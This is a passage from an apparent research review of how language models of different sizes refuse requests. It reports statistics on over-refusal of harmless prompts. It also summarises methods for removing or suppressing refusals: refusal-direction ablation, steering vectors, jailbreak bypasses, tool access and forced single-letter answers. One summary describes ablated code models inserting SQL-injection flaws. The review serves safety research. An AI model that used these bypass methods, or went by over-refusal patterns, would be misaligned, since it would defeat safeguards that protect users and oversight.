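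The mix of training examples affects the threshold too. In early experiments, Qwen found that doubling the share of safe examples led a classifier to label some borderline prompts safe instead of unsafe. Smaller chat models could likewise refuse more or less often than larger ones if their developer trains them on a different mix.

In other classifier series, larger models were not reliably better. Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) averaged 79.4 on the English prompts, while Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) averaged 75.9. ShieldGemma's 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions scored 70.4 and 70.0, though the larger one did better on RTP-LX (61.4 compared with 55.4). Qwen3Guard's smallest model beat all four on both measures. The two Llama Guards belong to different generations. Developers also disagree about what counts as harmful, so a low score may partly reflect a different policy.

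Lu and colleagues' results suggest that both size and training affect how well a model handles implied harm. On the dataset that emphasises implied hate, the Qwen3.5 models scored 59.4% at 2 billion parameters, 69.0% at 4 billion and 71.4% at 9 billion, so most of the gain came by 4 billion. Training other models for the task raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 66.1% to 78.2%, close to the 78.6% and 78.9% that two 8-billion-parameter models reached after the same training. These models come from different families, but the results suggest that training can make up for much of the difference in size.

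These tests don't establish how small a model can be and still recognise harm. The smallest classifier tested has 0.6 billion parameters and already does well on plain English requests. But it learned from over a million examples, many of them labelled by much larger Qwen models. A chat model of the same size may receive far less safety training and recognise harm less reliably.

### Do alarming words affect small models more?

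Collu and colleagues' probes suggested that much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is visible in their vocabulary. A model could therefore do well on simple tests by reacting to words such as "kill" and "bomb". The harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench are meant to expose this shortcut.

If small models relied more on individual words because they understood less, a stray alarming word should affect them more than it affects large models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found the opposite in the Qwen3.5 family. They added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 harmful prompts that every model in the study answered at least some of the time. In a separate chat, they asked each model to name the word that didn't belong.

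| Qwen3.5 model | Refusal rate before | Increase in percentage points | Prompts where it reliably named the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 10% | 10 | 11 |
| 2B | 22% | 38 | 6 |
| 4B | 22% | 37 | 111 |
| 9B | 17% | 46 | 125 |
| 27B | 22% | 49 | 127 |

The largest model could nearly always identify the out-of-place word, yet the word raised its refusal rate the most. The smallest model rarely identified the word, and its refusal rate rose the least. Refusal rates rose by 11 to 29 points in three models from other families, all with fewer than 5 billion parameters, so training or design also seems to matter.

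The original requests were harmful, so refusing more of them was not a mistake. Harmless prompts provide a clearer test, but Zhang and colleagues ran that test only on Qwen3.5 4B. Adding one of ten strongly charged words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the model's refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In almost all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have misunderstood what the user wanted, which is slightly different from refusing just because the word was there.

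Zhang and colleagues also replaced the most alarming word in harmless OR-Bench prompts with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 5 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B and by 29 in Qwen3.5 27B, with the other models in between. Llama had refused only 13% of these prompts before the change, so its rate could have fallen by at most 13 points.

Some of the effect came from changes in meaning. One independent judge model classified only a third of the rewritten prompts as equivalent to the originals. Among those, the substitution still reduced refusals by 5 to 19 points, so wording mattered too.

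The models did take context into account. XSTest uses "kill" in both harmless and harmful prompts, and the direction that Zhang and colleagues had derived from alarming words still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with a ranking accuracy of 0.94 to 0.998 (0.5 is chance). A model can evidently distinguish what "kill" means in different sentences even when the word itself affects too strongly whether it refuses.

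Safety training examples may cause models to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to harmless wording that appears in harmful training examples. If many of those examples begin "Give me detailed instructions for", a model may learn to associate that phrase with refusal. The study found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to such phrases in its activations than the harmless requests it answered.

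Developers can choose training examples that make over-refusal less likely. For Qwen3Guard, Qwen paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Removing the stock apology from training refusals, as Kim and Kim did, also helps. A small model's over-refusal may therefore come more from its training examples than from a limited ability to understand the request.

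### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers that follow the instruction.

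A model's activations reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction and whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt. The evidence came from mistakes, when a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model would answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that it would answer. Harmless requests that the model would refuse resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt.

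To test whether these differences affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction from each position. Adding either direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer on harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left the answer unchanged.

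Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. That part of the test is hard to interpret because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so refusal steering could favour it whatever the model judged. In the comments on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether these "No" answers were refusals at all. The researchers replied that the direction may work superficially, by making refusal words more likely. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, since a general push towards refusal would not produce it.

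Other results suggest that models can still recognize a harmful request when they fail to refuse it. Some jailbreaks, as well as training that taught models to accept harmful requests, suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal intact. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 8B caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same separation between the two signals and trains models to link them more closely.

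Zhao and colleagues did not compare model sizes, and their method may work less well in very small models. In 71 of 75 training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, readings along a harmfulness direction depended mainly on the instruction's last token. Still, a low refusal rate alone is weak evidence that a small model fails to recognise harm. Mistral 7B rarely refused in Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, but a refusal direction taken from it still worked in other models.

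### Refusing for lack of knowledge

If small models refused because they didn't know the answer, they should also refuse harmless questions that are too hard for them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended.

Qwen3 1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, gave wrong answers to 51% and refused 19%. Every refusal was on a question about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. It gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the obscure older questions and refused none of them. Recent dates seem to have prompted the refusals more than missing knowledge did.

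This makes ignorance an unlikely general explanation for refusals of harmful requests, at least in models like this one. It fits the earlier finding that weak models sometimes comply with harmful requests but produce vague or repetitive text. But none of these studies matched harmful requests with harmless questions of equal difficulty, which would be the most direct test.

Steering gave similar results. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal, most of its made-up answers began like refusals, but only about a third became complete refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers unchanged. Steering seems to affect how a reply begins more than what the model knows.

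The activations of some small models contain information about whether the model is likely to be right. Kazei trained probes to predict this from activations before the model began its answer, and compared them with predictions from the question's text alone. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, using Llama 3.2 3B's activations improved the accuracy of these predictions by 21 and 25 percentage points. The gain was several times that for Qwen3 1.7B on one set and about twice on the other.

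Size does not explain the difference well. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 4B changed the gain by less than 2 points. Kazei points to training instead, because Llama 3's developers included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. The comparison involves only a few models, and Kazei did not test Llama 3 without that stage, so the role of training is plausible but unproven.

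Larger models can also be bad at identifying which questions to refuse. In *RefusalBench* by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), which is separate from the biology test of the same name discussed earlier, models answer questions from supplied documents. The researchers altered the questions or documents so that some questions had no reliable answer, for example because a key fact was missing or two statements contradicted each other. A model had to refuse these questions and give the right reason.

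Among the leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single documents, giving the correct refusal and reason in 73.0% of cases. Its score fell to 36.1% with several documents. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Its sensitivity, as defined above, was at most about 1.5, and its threshold was close to −1. It gave the right reason only 54.1% of the time, so detecting a problem and identifying it are partly separate skills.

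The study compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1, Qwen1.5 and OLMo 2 families, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Models that answered more accurately were not consistently better at refusing, and the researchers conclude that scale alone does not improve this skill. They found that later training affected it more. A larger model may therefore know more answers without getting better at declining when it doesn't know one.

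Refusals due to harm and refusals due to missing knowledge are also hard to tell apart inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared them using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one unanswerable prompt, one unsafe prompt, and two answerable versions of the same requests. For example, the unanswerable prompt might name a fictional person, and the unsafe one might ask for something sensitive about a real person.

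The study calculated one refusal direction for safety refusals and another for knowledge refusals in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but accuracy was only 58% to 63% when probes were trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals. The two types became easier to distinguish in later layers, so the researchers suggested that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

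Some of the overlap may come from the prompts. A model might refuse a request for a fictional person's phone number on privacy grounds, even though nobody has that number, so a few "knowledge" refusals may be safety refusals. But if the two types do share most of a direction, erasing it could stop both, and researchers could not tell from the lost refusal whether the model had recognised harm or lacked an answer.

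## Does taking refusal away change what a model can do?

Removing refusal leaves most of a model's measured abilities about the same, and a small model that couldn't do a task before still can't do it afterwards. Researchers have tested this with directional ablation and with weight edits that have the same effect. In the clearest test, removing refusal raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a harmful coding task from 0% to about 90%, but did not improve a 3-billion-parameter model's. However, models that write out their reasoning often did worse on hard maths and science questions after ablation.

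### Unwilling or unable

A model that gives no harmful help may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. Its success rate combines the two:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{share of requests attempted} \times \text{share of attempts that succeed}$$

Suppose two models each give usable help with 20% of harmful requests. The first refuses the other 80%, while the second tries every request but fails at 80% of them. If ability doesn't depend on the refusal direction, erasing that direction should leave the second model's success rate at 20% and raise the first model's to 100%, provided the requests it used to refuse are no harder than the rest.

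If refusal and ability are separate, removing refusal should leave ability intact, and any remaining gap between small and large models should be due to ability. If the first model stayed near 20% after ablation, either the ablation damaged it or refusal and ability depend on some of the same mechanisms.

### Three code-writing models

*Willing but Unable* ran this test on Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to rewrite 70 safe Python programs to make them vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Twenty were longer web applications and 50 were short snippets. The researchers wanted realistic flawed programs for training software that detects security flaws.

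The researchers ran the original version of each model on the whole set three times and did the same with refusal removed. Three automatic checkers searched the outputs for the flaw, and two of the researchers reviewed every output that a checker flagged.

| Programs | Model | Refused before removal | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 3B | 0% | 32% | 25% |
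| Web applications | 7B | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| Web applications | 14B | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Short snippets | 3B | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| Short snippets | 7B | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| Short snippets | 14B | 100% | 0% | 97% |

After refusal was removed, no model refused more than 2% of requests. Before the removal, success on the web applications fell as model size increased, but afterwards both larger models did far better than the smallest.

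The 3-billion-parameter model had rarely refused, so there was almost no refusal to remove. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed an unrelated part of the program. It seems to have accepted the request but been unable to carry it out.

The 7-billion-parameter model allows a more direct comparison because it refused only some of the web applications. It originally attempted 16 of 60 and succeeded on 13 (81%). With refusal removed, it succeeded on 54 of 60 (90%), a difference that could easily be chance given only 16 original attempts. The model was therefore about as good at the requests it used to refuse as at the ones it had accepted. It had also refused 73% of the web applications and 5% of the other set of programs, but after the removal it succeeded on about 90% of each.

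The edit could have damaged the models, and the best check is to look at cases where they rarely refused before it. The smallest model on both sets and the 7-billion-parameter model on the snippets refused at most 7% of requests before the edit. Their success rates fell by 2 to 7 points afterward, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. All three rates fell, though, so the edit may have done slight damage.

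### Limits of the coding test

The study covers one model family, one programming language and one kind of flaw. Its results show one large increase in ability between 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Willing but Unable* describes ability as rising smoothly with size, but three sizes are too few to show that, especially when two of them are near the top of the scale.

The researchers used a lighter edit on the smallest model than on the other two, but this can't explain its success rate, which was already low before the edit. They also ran all the models in compressed form, which may hurt a small model more than a large one and could explain some of the gap. They did not systematically repeat the test without compression.

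The scoring may also have missed some successes, because the researchers counted an output as a failure if no checker flagged it. They argue that any missed successes would only make the gap between sizes look smaller, but they seem more likely to make it look larger. With refusal removed, 123 of the smallest model's 210 outputs were unflagged, compared with 22 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so more of the smallest model's successes could have been missed. Still, about 100 of those 123 would have to be successes to close the gap.

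The published counts also imply that the reviewers ended up confirming every flagged output. In 125 cases, only the broadest checker had flagged the output, and it flags database commands assembled from pieces of text whether or not a user controls any of those pieces. The success rates may therefore be somewhat too high at every model size.

### Ordinary abilities before and after ablation

Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing the refusal direction from their 13 chat models also weakened abilities unrelated to harmful requests. They gave each model standard tests before and after the removal, including MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows the change in scores in percentage points.

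| Family | Sizes (parameters) | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | −0.1, −2.0, +0.2, −0.7 | −0.3, −6.3, −1.0, +0.8 | −4.6, −3.7, −2.5, −1.4 |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | −0.6, −1.4 | −1.6, +0.5 | −5.9, −3.5 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | −0.1, +0.1 | −0.3, −0.7 | −5.4, −2.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | −0.7, 0.0, +0.1 | −0.4, −0.3, +1.5 | −3.7, −1.4, −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | −0.8, −0.1 | −1.6, −0.4 | −3.4, −2.3 |

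Scores on ARC, the set of science questions, changed by about a point at most. Outside TruthfulQA, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and also scored lower on MMLU, and Yi 34B, whose MMLU score fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

The GSM8K results are the most reassuring because multi-step arithmetic is easy to disrupt. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) points out that a small disturbance at one step can carry through to a wrong final answer.

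TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues note that the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models learn to refuse. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Llama 3 8B normally replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they are. With refusal removed, it offered reasons why governments might hide the truth. The model may have retained the facts but become less likely to contradict the user, which would fit its nearly unchanged MMLU score.

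TruthfulQA scores fell less in the larger models of all five families. If size had no effect, this pattern would appear only about once in a thousand tries. Larger models may know more of the correct answers and so depend less on general caution, but these scores aren't enough to confirm that.

### What a safety score measures

Safety scores should be read with the difference between willingness and ability in mind. Before refusal was removed, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter code models produced flawed web applications at fairly similar rates, 32% and 22%, so a judge that scores harmful results would rate them as roughly equally safe. But they differed widely in willingness, since the smaller model attempted every request and the larger one attempted about a quarter.

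Better coding skills would make the smaller model more harmful. The larger model already has those skills, so removing its refusals would be enough to make it more harmful.

Some scoring methods combine willingness and ability on purpose. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score each reply as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

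where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. This matches people's judgments of harm well. On 1,361 replies with human ratings, the new method's scores were too high by only 0.01 on average, while counting every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful gave scores that were too high by 0.48.

An average of such scores can still hide whether a model is safe because it refuses or because it can't answer well. A model that answers everything with vague text worth 0.2 gets the same average as one that refuses four requests in five and answers the fifth perfectly. HarmBench, which counts a clear attempt as a success, comes closer to measuring willingness alone. Willingness and ability can also change by very different amounts. Young cites a study in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to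 0.50.

The share of harmless replies that are failed answers rather than refusals can depend on the language of the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited replies that had been counted as harmless from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For requests in English, 70.1% of them were real refusals. In six other languages, 23.3% to 60.8% were real refusals, and 37.5% to 71.2% were failures to produce a usable answer. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids confusing the two by counting "I can't do that" separately from refusals on grounds of harm. It also warns that a model may be unwilling to help even if it never says so.

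### Comparing with a model that never learned to refuse

Ablation is an indirect way to find out what a model could do without its refusals. A developer can instead test a "helpful-only" version, trained to assist users but not to refuse. Developers often train for both at once, so they may have to build this version specially, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

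Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to make the same comparison with public models. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, then lifted the refusals by various methods. The questions have known answers, and the original models supply a baseline, so the researchers could calculate how much accuracy each method cost:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy on answered questions}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

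Counting only the questions a model answered separates its ability from its willingness to answer. Some methods of bypassing refusals restored nearly all of the original accuracy, so learning to refuse had not destroyed the ability. Others got the model to answer but reduced its accuracy by up to 92%. A low score after a bypass may therefore be caused by the method rather than by a lack of ability.

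Larger models did not lose less in this study, which compared models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among more recent Claude models, the more capable ones did lose less. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, with larger losses on reasoning than on recall.

### When ablation harms reasoning

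Ablation can impair models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four such models on competition maths, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. Ablation lowered scores in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%.

The researchers suggest that the refusal direction is partly entangled with general abilities. But a small disturbance also has more chances to cause an error during long reasoning, so removing an unrelated direction might do similar damage. Comparing the effects of removing each direction would help separate these explanations.

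In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating one version of the refusal direction left 39.9% of replies unfinished, up from 2.4%, and some of the reasoning turned into loops or gibberish. Ablating another version left only 4.1% unfinished. The study gave unfinished replies a harm score of zero, the same as refusals, so a model that often fails to finish its replies can score as safe.

Ablation can also remove an ability closely related to safety, that of recognizing when a reply was forced. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, forced models to begin a reply with words that led into a harmful answer, then asked whether they had meant to say it. Before ablation, the six models chosen for it, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, said they had not meant these replies more often than they said so of their ordinary ones. After ablation, that difference almost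 disappeared. Removing a random direction also reduced it in most cases, so general disruption to the model may be part of the cause.

Researchers can't rule out such damage just because a model's output probabilities barely change, since Young found that a small change in first-token probabilities did not guarantee a small loss of ability. If ablation damages a model, its success rate afterwards underestimates what it could do before. The 14-billion-parameter code model's success rate of 88% to 97% is therefore good evidence of ability. A low rate is harder to interpret, unless the model did just as badly before ablation on requests it was already willing to attempt, as the 3-billion-parameter model did.

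## Can equal safety scores hide different mechanisms?

Equal safety scores can hide different mechanisms. Models that refuse the same share of harmful requests in ordinary chat can behave very differently once researchers steer them or change the format of the request. Some of these differences are between small and large models, and others are between models of the same size. None of the studies below isolates size as the cause.

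### Steering away political refusals

Many Chinese language models refuse both questions about Chinese politics and harmful requests. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove the political refusals while keeping the safety refusals. For each model, they compared activations on political questions it refused with those on prompts it answered, such as maths, code and everyday conversation. They turned the difference into a steering vector and used it to push the model away from refusing.

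The study tested three Qwen models. One has 80 billion parameters and reasons before answering. The other two have 4 billion each, and only one of them reasons. A judge model labelled the replies and counted evasive or propagandistic answers as refusals. The safety test was JailbreakBench, which has 100 plainly harmful requests.

| Model | Political refusals before, after | JailbreakBench refusals before, after |
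|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92%, 24% | 99%, 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81%, 35% | 98%, 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89%, 33% | 99%, 55% |

Before steering, the models' safety scores were within one request of each other. Steering left the large model's score unchanged but lowered the small models' scores by 20 and 44 points. The large model lost more political refusals than the small models did, so weaker steering doesn't explain why it kept its safety refusals.

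García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that the large model represents different types of refusal separately, so a vector can target one type, and that the small models merge them. They did not test this by comparing the directions for political and safety refusals inside each model.

Steering quality could explain much of the gap. The researchers tried eight combinations of data and method on the 80-billion-parameter model, and its 99% safety score was the best of the eight results. With the other seven, its score fell to between 81% and 92%. One of those seven vectors left it refusing 33% of political questions and 81% of harmful requests, very close to the small reasoning model's 35% and 78%. The researchers tried only one combination on each small model, and a small model might also have done better with eight attempts.

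Training matters too. After steering, the two 4-billion-parameter models differed by 23 points on JailbreakBench, slightly more than the 21 points between the small and large reasoning models.

The architectures also differ. The large model is a mixture of experts that, according to Qwen, uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token and has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The study calls its small models "Qwen3-Next-4B", presumably meaning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions in Qwen's published configuration. If so, the large model has the narrower stream, and extra room for separate directions can't explain its result. Its experts might specialise in different kinds of request, but the study didn't examine the experts.

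Even in the large model, the separation was incomplete, and the steering was less selective than you would expect from the safety score. When the researchers reversed the steering to cause refusals, they raised the model's refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to 72% with a modest effect on general prompts. Steering strongly enough to reach 100% made it refuse most general prompts as well. Removing political refusals also lowered its score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%, while the small models lost less than a point.

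### Same refusals, different causes

Three invented models show why the results fit more than one explanation. Each model refuses a prompt when a score passes 1.

- **Model A** has a single score for harm and political sensitivity. Harmful and political prompts both get 1.5.
- **Model B** has two separate scores. A harmful prompt gets 1.5 on one, and a political prompt gets 1.5 on the other.
- **Model C** has a single score like Model A, but harmful prompts get 4 and political prompts get 1.5.

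All three models refuse every harmful and every political prompt, so their refusal rates are identical. Suppose steering lowers the score for political prompts by 0.8. Models A and C have only one score, so this also lowers the score for harmful prompts. Model A then answers both kinds of prompt, since each scores 0.7. Models B and C answer the political prompts but still refuse the harmful ones.

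In García-Ferrero and colleagues' explanation, the small models resemble Model A and the large one resembles Model B. But the large model could equally resemble Model C, which has one shared mechanism and a wider safety margin. A stronger push would help distinguish Model B from Model C, because lowering the score by 3.5 would end Model C's safety refusals but not Model B's.

A refusal rate measures how many prompts pass the threshold for refusal, but not by how much. The steered 80-billion-parameter model scored 99% on plain requests, but its safety refusals may have become easier to overcome with a jailbreak without lowering that score.

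*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, makes the general point that test scores predict behaviour elsewhere only if the model has learned the intended mechanism, something the scores can't establish.

Sometimes a test can't show whether a model responds to risk. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gave Minerva-7B 124 pairs of prompts, each with a risky request and a closely matched safe one. The model refused only the risky request in 22 pairs, answered both requests in 59, and refused both out of caution in 20. In the 79 pairs where it answered both or refused both, the answers alone can't show whether the model detected the difference in risk.

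Models with similar ability scores can also differ in refusal behaviour. In Kazei's test of factual knowledge, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each answered 30% to 32% of the questions correctly. But when asked about events after its training data ended, Llama refused 475 of the 487 questions it failed to answer correctly, a policy the other two did not share.

Looking inside the model narrows the possible mechanisms, but not always to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation of a behaviour in networks small enough to allow it, and finds that several incompatible ones pass the standard tests.

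The number of valid explanations for a model's behaviour grows rapidly with model size, according to earlier research described in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), and this complicates comparisons between sizes. The paper itself searched Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Varying the input led to circuits with different components that did the same job. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the alternative circuits in its tests were not interchangeable. Finding different components in a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms until researchers have tested what those components do.

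### When the format changes

A change of format can separate models that look the same in chat. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tested eight models on the same harmful requests in two settings. In one, the model replied in ordinary text. In the other, it could carry out the request with software tools, for example by changing a file. Three model families had two sizes each:

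| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B, 32B | 97.1%, 96.8% | 53.7%, 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 94.1%, 89.2% | 9.6%, 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 12B, 31B | 93.5%, 94.5% | 78.0%, 67.3% |

In chat, the two sizes in each family were within 5 points of each other. With tools, the gaps grew to between 11 and 51 points. The larger model refused less often in Qwen3 and Gemma 4 but far more often in Llama 3.1, so size had no consistent effect. The study used a judge model to score chat replies but checked for harmful commands when models had tools, so the change in scoring may account for some of the difference between the two settings.

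The researchers also added the tool setting in steps. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference by itself. Showing the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for a reply in ordinary text. Telling the models to use the tools lowered the rates further.

The models' activations still contained clear information about whether a request was harmful. But at the same measured level of harm, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools, which suggests a higher threshold for refusing. The harm signal also depended on partly different neurons in chat and with tools. In all seven models that weren't mixtures of experts, silencing the neurons most important to the signal in one setting weakened it there more than silencing the other setting's neurons did. A refusal rate from chat may therefore be a poor guide to how the same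 model refuses when it has tools.

Whether a model refuses can even depend on the format of the answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B the 3,668 questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as multiple choice and in an open-ended form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused when open-ended, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the others.

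The cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of a typical refusal opening was about 50% when the prompt showed the answer options without that instruction. Adding the instruction cut it to about 5%.

Llama's activations also changed. Their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 on open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but fell below 0.04 on the multiple-choice versions, close to the value for harmless prompts.

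Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they silenced the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while silencing random heads had little effect. This supports their explanation, but most of the refusals did not return, so those heads can account for only part of the effect. The same test did not bring refusals back in Qwen.

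Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't test whether size changes the effect. But it shows a risk in using multiple-choice tests to compare models of different sizes. If wrong answers count as safe, a small model can look safer than a large one because it knows less, even if the large model would refuse the same questions in conversation.

### Refusing after reasoning

When a model replies immediately, its first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, which gives it more opportunity to move toward a refusal or away from one.

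*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the chain of thought affects the outcome. For each prompt, each of four models wrote five chains of thought and then five replies to each chain. The researchers rated how fully each reply complied, from 0 to 1. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, the average standard deviation of the ratings was 0.212 across all replies to the same prompt, but 0.108 across replies that followed the same chain of thought. For GPT-OSS-20B, the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003. The chain of thought therefore influences whether a model refuses.

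In the DeepSeek distillation, the opening sentences that settled whether the model refused often differed only slightly, and they had similar effects in a second model that had learned from the same teacher. This looks more like a reflex at the start of the reasoning than like the model weighing reasons for and against refusing.

The study also calculated two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The two were generally dissimilar. The researchers then erased each direction and tested the models on 24 prompts that all four had always refused. The table shows the average compliance ratings:

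| Model | End-of-prompt direction erased | Chain-of-thought direction erased |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, Llama 8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek distillation, Qwen 7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

All four models had the same refusal rate on these prompts before ablation. The largest difference afterwards was between the two DeepSeek distillations, which are nearly the same size and had the same teacher. With only 24 prompts, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Ablation also impaired these models' reasoning, so a higher compliance rating doesn't mean ablation removed only refusal.

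Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They used the same Llama-based DeepSeek distillation and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering it away from refusal had different effects depending on the chain of thought:

| Chain of thought | Steering during the reply | Requests answered |
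|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Newly written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Newly written under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to protect the refusal, since steering worked better without it. But reasoning written under steering led the model to answer almost half the requests even after steering stopped. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the text jointly maintain refusal. However, they don't report how often the model answered with neither reasoning nor steering, so it isn't clear how much of the 70% answer rate came from steering.

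The two studies show how much the choice of intervention matters. Both used the same model and a direction taken from the end of the prompt. Erasing the direction gave an average compliance rating of 0.29, while steering against it made the model answer 94% of requests. The prompts and scoring also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Refusal after reasoning seems to differ in kind from immediate refusal in one respect, because the model can read and act on what it has already written. It is less clear whether the reasons in that text affect the outcome. Yang and colleagues noticed ethical arguments in the original reasoning but didn't test whether removing them would change the result.

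Reasoning also has little consistent effect on how refusals are worded. When Li and colleagues compared four models with and without reasoning, the frequency of each refusal feature changed by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The effect was larger in Qwen3 32B, where the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%.

None of these studies compares reasoning models of different sizes trained in the same way. García-Ferrero and colleagues' small reasoning model kept more safety refusals than the small model without reasoning, which fits the idea that reasoning can make a model harder to steer. But the two models received different amounts of steering.

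### What to measure at each size

A fair comparison would begin with a small and a large model that have similar refusal rates on the same prompts. Researchers could then measure several things that the refusal rate leaves out:

| Measurement | What a difference between sizes could reveal |
|---|---|
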